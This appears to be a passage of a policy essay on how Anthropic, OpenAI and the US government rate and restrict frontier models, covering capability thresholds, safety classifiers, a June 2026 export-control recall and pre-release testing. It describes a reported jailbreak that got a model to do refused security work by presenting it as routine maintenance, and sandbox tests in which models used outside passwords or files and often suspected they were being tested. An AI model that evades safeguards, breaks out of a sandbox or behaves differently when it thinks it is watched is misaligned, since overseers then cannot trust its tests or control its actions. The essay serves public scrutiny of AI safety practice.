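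Anthropic took this to mean that the model might cancel out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading, but six pairs are too few to establish it. If the final order had been random, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Every pair also had the model, so nobody observed how they would have done without it. The graders guessed the figure for working days.

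### Who decides, and what happens at the border

Anthropic's specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but that this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The main reasons against CB-2 were that the model seldom had original ideas and failed to see how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic also gave some weight to a general pattern, familiar from software engineering, of models doing worse in real work than in tidy tests.

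Anthropic still added controls to Fable 5, which launched with safeguards covering most biology and chemistry, whereas earlier models had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic judged the remaining risk low, though higher than for any previous model. It also acknowledged that a determined state might well obtain the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights.

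Tightening controls gradually as a model approaches a threshold is a sensible way to handle a borderline result, because the danger doesn't jump at the threshold and the exact rating then matters less. However, it makes it harder for outsiders to predict what a rating will lead to. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and earlier Opus models all counted as CB-1 or close to it, but the public got quite different access to each.

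The later versions got the same rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again placed the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic ran new exercises for version 5.2, and the AI commentator thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

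The 15 days for Mythos 5.2 can't be compared with the 40 to 95 days for Mythos 5 because the tasks were different, so these figures don't show whether successive models are approaching the threshold. Repeating an old exercise would show the trend, but it would also let a developer tune its models to a familiar test.

### How good the models are at hacking

A model reaches Tier 2, Anthropic's formal threshold for hacking, if it can run cyber operations entirely by itself, develop new means of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. According to thezvi, Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 has not reached Tier 2. The company still restricts the Mythos models largely because of their hacking skills, so in this field too its release decisions don't depend only on whether a model has crossed the top threshold.

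The largest published test is Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, a set of 1,829 software flaws that other people had already found and published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The difference of about 150 flaws is far too large to be chance. Still, public flaws are an imperfect stand-in for unknown ones, particularly if the model's training data included descriptions of them.

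Most evidence on unknown flaws comes from users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Both companies had early access as partners, and neither report is a controlled trial.

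After finding a flaw, an attacker must still write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks on the exploit benchmark ExploitGym, and some of the 869 are impossible. In June, Mythos 5 had scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests of exploit development but only modestly above Mythos Preview.

The gap between the restricted tier and the public one has since narrowed. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 on its other hacking evaluations. The article also gives the CVE Rediscovery result as 14.4% better than Mythos 5.1's, which puts Mythos 5.1 at about 78%. So a model that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users in September did worse on this test than Opus 5.5 did without its safeguards two months later.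 Opus 5.5 has hacking safeguards similar to Fable's, and without them the separation between the two tiers would mean little.

### From a dangerous model to a safer service

Fable's safeguards begin with safety classifiers that screen requests for hacking, biology and chemistry, some work on building frontier models, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Anthropic explains on its help pages that the classifiers read everything that goes into the model, including files and search results, so a user can trigger them with text that somebody else wrote.

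When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. In version 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers blocked hacking requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Either way, as long as the classifiers work, Fable gives users no more help in a blocked field than the older model would. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, which is why a model with Mythos's abilities could enter a lower risk class.

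The fallback model also has to be safe. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1 happened on the fallback model. A break there is better than one on Mythos, but it means each fallback model needs a rating too.

Screening can be useful even if it misses some dangerous requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety classifiers miss one dangerous request in ten and that an attack takes five steps, each screened separately. An attacker who gets one try at each step succeeds with probability 0.1⁵, or one time in 100,000. A real attacker would retry after each block and need ten tries per step on average. The whole attack would then take about 50 requests, of which the classifiers would block 45. That many blocks on one account are easy to notice if someone keeps the records and reviews them.

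For this reason, Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers who had paid for it to keep nothing. It promised not to train models on the data and to log each time an employee viewed it. Some companies can't accept this rule because they handle secrets of their own. With version 5.2, Anthropic began testing a system that monitors prompts and answers in the customer's own storage. Anthropic lets eligible customers go without retention until they adopt the new system.

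The calculation fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, because then every step succeeds on the first try. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for one, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief period of testing, so it might have been completed with more time. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and expensive.

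Restricting the task is another option. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan the customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs. Customers get much of the defensive benefit but can't give the model other instructions, so Anthropic doesn't have to vet them as strictly.

### The cost in blocked requests

At launch, the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Nearly all of the interrupted users were probably harmless, because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, so that a million sessions include 100 malicious ones. If the classifiers interrupt 50,000 sessions and catch all 100, the other 49,900 interruptions, or 99.8%, affect harmless users.

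The safeguards hindered biologists most. Anthropic had deliberately made them too broad so that it could release Fable sooner, and then narrowed them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. Health professionals benefited most from the change. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

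With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let all users look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests overall than 5.1, with about 40% fewer blocked in biology and about 60% fewer in hacking. If 5.1 blocked biology requests at the same rate as Fable 5 did after the August change, for every 100 biology requests blocked at launch, 15 were blocked in August and about 9 in November.

Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as before. The number of blocked requests can't confirm this, since it includes both harmless and dangerous ones. A better test would measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests and how often they let dangerous ones through.

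Harmless work can also suffer in less visible ways. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its safeguards against hacking interfered with unrelated tasks. Since the two models have identical weights, the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well.

thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* responds to complaints about blocking by arguing that users should compare Fable with Opus, not with an unrestricted Mythos, which Anthropic would never have released to them. A user whom Fable sends back to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have used Opus all the time. This is right for the individual user, at least if Fable's price and data rules are acceptable. It doesn't settle whether the restrictions are broader than necessary, and the rapid cuts to them after launch suggest that at first they were.

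### Similar levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers use comparable scales. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open up new ones. It requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. In biology, High is close to CB-1 because both concern people with basic training and known weapons. Critical, like CB-2, concerns new weapons.

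The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets separate levels for fields such as hacking and biological weapons, and the company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one. All three developers first rate a model's ability without safeguards, then consider what safeguards a release would need. They also make the final decision themselves.

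### Whether a developer can grade itself

Anthropic earns money when it releases a model, and it also ran most of the tests and interprets the results. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never says which result would have changed its mind. The scores rise a little with each model, and the company decides afterwards whether they have risen enough. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers of the 5.1 rating urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, enlarge its trials with human participants, and commission independent risk assessments. They knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May.

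Anthropic's defenders can point out that it allows outside testing. UK AISI, the evaluator METR and the firm Frontier Design all tested the model behind version 5.2 before release. Anthropic also published the evidence against its own CB-2 rating, including the rice exercise, and withheld Mythos Preview from customers who would have paid for it, which a company trying to hide the danger would be unlikely to do.

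But a company that acts well once may still act badly the next time, when a competitor could be closer behind. Outsiders also depend on what the company chooses to disclose. The Centre for AI Security and Safety in Norway examined the June rating in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but it assessed how transparent and verifiable the documentation was and did not evaluate the models. An AI developer could keep running most of the tests, as drug companies do, if an independent body could see the raw results and reject the rating.

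A company can also easily change rules it wrote itself. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for AI research.

The AI research threshold has already caused a dispute. A model reaches it if, among other things, Anthropic observes AI doubling the pace of the company's progress or expects it to. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. thezvi objects that the best estimate of the speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so nobody could rule out a doubling. The day after releasing the model, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from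 future models. The two statements are compatible if the first was only about Mythos 5.2, but someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position.

A developer can have good reasons to change a threshold. Anthropic wrote its first ones before anyone had seen a model like Mythos, and keeping a badly worded test for consistency can do harm, as the DEA's five tests for medical use did. But a change looks suspicious if the developer makes it just as one of its models approaches the threshold. The developer could remove much of that suspicion by announcing changes well before the next rating and, for a while, reporting results under both the old and new wording.

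The tests may also miss an ability altogether. Anthropic's biologists did not build what the model designed, so they don't know whether it would have worked. Red-teamers with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5, which suggests that a better team might get more still. Even the version trained without refusals occasionally held back on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this happened too rarely to matter.

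Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. This makes one of the more encouraging results harder to interpret. In over 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The model may have become better behaved or better at recognising a test, and the percentages alone don't show which.

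Anthropic relies on several kinds of evidence at once. It tests versions of the model from different points in training, monitors the training itself, reads transcripts of its employees' use, and studies the model's internal workings. These methods have different weaknesses, so an ability is less likely to go undetected by all of them than by any single one. If they all miss one, Anthropic can still change the service. After the June shutdown, it trained an additional safety classifier against the bypass that had prompted concern, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes, and applied the classifier to every Fable user.

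## The June 2026 export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department restricted it so tightly that the company switched it off for everyone. The government in effect reclassified the model after release, over Anthropic's objections. Commerce withdrew the restriction 18 days later without publishing the standard it had used to judge the model.

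### From release to recall and back

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Anyone with an account | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce barred all foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of organisations | No customers | Listed organisations |
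| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the controls | No customers yet | Listed organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | Anyone with an account | Listed organisations, with other partners to follow |

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, which refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a later quarrel over Mythos. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

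Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

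On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the models, and at about 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic declined. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees and foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, although the order had not required a complete shutdown. For foreign staff, the order was stricter than a risk class that permits internal use. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

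### A letter instead of a rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States. It also regulates "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country. Usually a company can check a public list to see whether its product needs a licence. BIS can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter to notify it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

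The letter to Anthropic took effect at once, bound only Anthropic, and contained no test that OpenAI or Google could apply to their own models. A published rule, by contrast, applies to every company whose product fits the description, and the public can often comment on a draft. Other departments review applications for export licences, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that they had not formally reviewed the letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

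The letter also had no expiry date and was to remain in force until BIS replaced it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By contrast, even a temporary scheduling order for a drug requires notice and eventually lapses.

Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and Commerce had apparently never used it before. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

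It was also doubtful whether Anthropic had exported anything. Customers received answers to their prompts, but never the model weights. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

Commerce could reply that distillation lets customers copy some of a model's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on deemed exports exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein has a better argument for the government, which is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed for cyberattack tools. But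 Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane. No court settled whether the order was lawful, so the government can try the same method again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary tests in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days before the letter.

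### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's researchers gave Fable software with known flaws. The model refused when they openly asked it to look for security problems, but did much the same work when they presented it as routine maintenance. This account, in Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026), comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review the report. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

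Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. At least eight models could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no uplift.

Matching results from weaker models don't show what else the bypass might have unlocked. A weaker model and an unguarded Fable may both find an easy flaw, but Fable has the same weights as Mythos and might go on to find a hard one. Testing this would require trying the technique on software whose flaws the weaker models miss. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work. The exploit demonstration fits the second claim poorly, since Anthropic's list of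 what Fable should block, published after the models returned, includes exploit development.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model. Their stronger argument was that defenders were losing a tool they needed.

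UK AISI found a different jailbreak that looked more serious. On the day of the release, AISI's Xander Davies announced that its testers had gotten malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. In two more days, they sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of a malicious task, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Reporting on the order nevertheless points mainly to Amazon's findings.

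Anthropic responded to those findings by training another safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), though the roughly 99 blocked attempts would be conspicuous. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

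Moussouris had predicted that any meaningful fix for the fault would make the model worse for defenders. She was right about the drawback, as the new safety classifier blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg (2026) noted that he did not explain why he thought so.

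Other officials gave fuller reasons to reporters. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House had asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at that level should go through the government first. Another person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had paused access or moved to fix the fault.

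The officials seem to have rated the model without its safeguards, as the testers of the invented model Alder did in their left-hand column. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 gave the same answers as Fable, because GPT-5.5 had no model like Mythos behind its safeguards. This is a better argument for intervening than anything in the Amazon report. But neither this argument nor a jailbreak of Fable explains why vetted defenders had to lose Mythos 5, since they already had it without the hacking safeguards. Distrust of Anthropic's partner list might explain it.

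Kessler said in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's testing centre. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards with and without the new safety classifier and found both versions extraordinarily strong. They must have made that comparison after the order, because Anthropic built the classifier in response to it. The public account of CAISI's findings also comes from Anthropic, which benefits from them.

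On 26 June Lutnick exempted the listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 controls, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that when Lutnick withdrew the controls by letter on 30 June, he cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks those promises or circumstances change, so access to the model depends partly on how Anthropic behaves.

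Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick for the missing standard on 18 June. They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them all the same way, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A developer would need the same answers to predict how the government might treat its next model.

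### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

After the order, Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, drafted a scale for judging such reports. The scale, which Anthropic calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. The right-hand column below is an estimate based on published accounts of Amazon's technique.

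| Criterion | What earns a high score | The reported technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results that take even experts well beyond existing tools | Zero, if weaker models do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Low to medium: several flaws, mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little work or skill with AI needed to mount an attack | Medium: simple prompts, but some manual work afterwards |
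| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to guess | High, certainly once the press had described it |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so on Anthropic's evidence the technique is CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to find and use. If testers gave it even one point because nobody knew how it would perform on harder software, the other three scores would count too. The rating therefore depends heavily on capability gain, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

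The comparison with existing tools also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but it lets developers lower a jailbreak's score by releasing stronger models. Five of the eight models Anthropic named in its comparison were its own.

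Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. An official who thought Amazon's technique could reach further could therefore argue for a higher level, but would at least have to give a reason.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a similar scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Its version adds a criterion for depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. That criterion would cover what made UK AISI's result worrying. CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other developers' models before the government chooses a response. Officials would then not have to rely on a developer's tests of its own product.

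### Whether to act before the facts are clear

The case for acting before a full investigation is that officials can restore access to a hosted model after a false alarm, but they can't undo a successful attack on a bank or power grid. They had a report from a company that knew the model well and had invested in its maker, and the maker had refused to pause. Waiting would have left Fable available to millions of people in the meantime.

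A calculation with invented figures illustrates the limits of this argument. Suppose a reported bypass has a 1% chance of being serious, and a serious one would cause $5 billion of damage in the week that testers need to check it. The expected damage is $50 million, so a shutdown that costs $30 million for the week is worthwhile. If the testers then find that weaker models do the same thing, the chance might fall to 0.1% and the expected damage to $5 million a week, one-sixth of the cost of keeping the model offline.

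So the argument supports at most a short pause with a deadline for testing, and only if such reports are rare, which they aren't. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing anything new. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise considers a jailbreak-proof model unattainable for now.

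Anthropic's objection is decisive against a rule that any jailbreak justifies recalling a model. It is weaker against a rule limited to models at Mythos's level, which would not have covered GPT-5.5. But since every safeguard can be bypassed somehow, even the narrower rule would keep all such models from the public unless officials also considered how much a particular jailbreak enabled users to do. The government ultimately accepted Fable's return with a safety classifier that blocked nearly all uses of one technique, so it did not require perfect safeguards.

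The shutdown also caused problems abroad. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight, and French politicians urged Europeans to rely on their own AI companies. If customers respond by switching to models they can download, a later recall cannot cut off their access.

### Why the recall worked

Anthropic could comply within five hours because the weights had stayed on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Customers had no copies of the weights, so they could not run the models once those computers stopped processing requests.

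A recall can't take back the answers a model has already given, so anyone who had used Fable to find a flaw on 10 June still knew about it on 13 June. But Anthropic was keeping 30 days of traffic, so it could search those first days for signs of abuse. Nobody can do that for a model running on private machines.

The recall was also broader than the order required. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, as the order allowed, if it had verified its users' nationality. Verification would be hard to arrange, because many requests come from other companies' software, and each company in the chain would have to know who was behind a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to trace which of their tools called the models automatically and which foreign employees could use them.

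If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Lutnick could have forbidden it to send out more copies, but by 12 June other people would have been sharing theirs. Downloaders wouldn't have needed Amazon's technique to get past the safety classifiers, because the classifiers don't come with the weights. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have since proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which CyberScoop describes as letting a federal agency order developers to build in the means to suspend or shut down their systems. Such a switch would work on a developer's own servers, but not on downloaded copies of a model like Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws as Fable and wasn't covered by the order.

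## Executive Order 14409: a secret government test before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, President Trump had told his officials to set up voluntary testing of such models before release. The tests would measure only hacking ability, and a model that scored above a secret threshold would be labelled a "covered frontier model". This label is the US government's own risk class, but unlike a drug schedule, its only formal effect is to give officials and selected defenders early access to the model.

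### What the president ordered

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns defence. In it, Trump told agencies to protect government computers and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. He also wanted a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate the repair of software flaws.

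In Section 3, Trump gave several departments 60 days to develop a secret benchmark (a standard set of tests) for hacking ability and to set a threshold on it. The NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. This determination could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both, so one official would set the standard and apply it.

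The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Trump set no limit on how long the partners then have the model before the public gets it. Unlike the 90-day deadline for scheduling a new medicine, the 30-day period limits how long officials may examine the model but doesn't oblige them to decide anything.

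The last clause of Section 3 rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to Just Security, Trump had pulled an earlier draft hours before a signing ceremony in May, amid concern that it would slow American companies competing with China. That draft was also voluntary, but it allowed 90 days and lacked the clause. Under another provision, nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't rely on the order to appeal.

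### A developer's route through the test

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and staff went through it with leading AI companies the next day. The White House had still not published it in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) in Lawfare. Trump had made only the benchmark and the threshold secret, but the official had told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

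Most of what outsiders know comes from briefing attendees who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) or to Nolan for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). If the developer of the invented model Alder volunteered for the test, the process would go roughly as follows.

| Step | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
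| The developer asks whether Alder is covered | The NSA director decides, using the secret benchmark | The tests, the threshold and the time an answer takes |
| It gives officials access | They want a version close to release, for up to 30 days | Whether they test it with its safeguards, without them, or both |
| Officials examine Alder | They keep it in a high-security environment and log all access; several offices take part | Which office has the last word |
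| Officials and the developer choose trusted partners | The partners get Alder before the public does | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| The developer releases Alder | The decision is formally its own | What officials do if they object |

It is unclear even which models are covered. The people briefed told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Trump's order mentions only a threshold of hacking ability.

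The difference matters because a threshold can stay fixed while the state of the art advances. Suppose the NSA sets the threshold at 60 points, and in June one model passes with 62. By December ten models pass, and the best scores 90. If the threshold were the only test, officials would review all ten. If a covered model must also be state of the art, they might review only the top two or three, and a new model that scored 65 would be released without review. That is reasonable if the new model gives little uplift, but someone would have to check that it does. According to Semafor, Politico's sources expected the reviews to cover only US developers' top products and to exempt cheaper ones.

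The preference for nearly finished models means that testers see what the public will get, but it leaves the developer little time to retrain the model if testers find a problem. During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model, which protects it from theft but may keep away the people best able to fix a fault.

### GPT-5.6 as a trial run

The government was already testing models before release when the order was issued. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so its testers can measure what the models can do without full safeguards,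 as Alder's testers did in their left-hand column. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in secret facilities.

Trump did not name CAISI in Section 3. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is only one of the bodies that the drafters of the benchmark must consult. CAISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the first model that the US government asked an American company to hold back before launch.

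Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support this. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* rated the strongest version, Sol, as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit development while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI placed it below the company's Critical level for hacking.

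On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved their participation, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI objected to making such previews the norm because they keep the best tools from ordinary users and network defenders.

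CAISI did further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source described the result as a green light, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not name any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

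Thirteen days is quick compared with drug scheduling, and the delay probably did OpenAI little lasting harm. It is hard to judge whether the delay made anyone safer, because neither side explained which faults the testers had found or what result would have blocked the release. OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, so it might have made some of the changes anyway. The officials were also improvising, since the framework wasn't finished until August.

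### British testers wait for American ones

In September the White House's caution began to affect another government's tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations and said that it was working with the US government to widen access, so UK AISI did not get the model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

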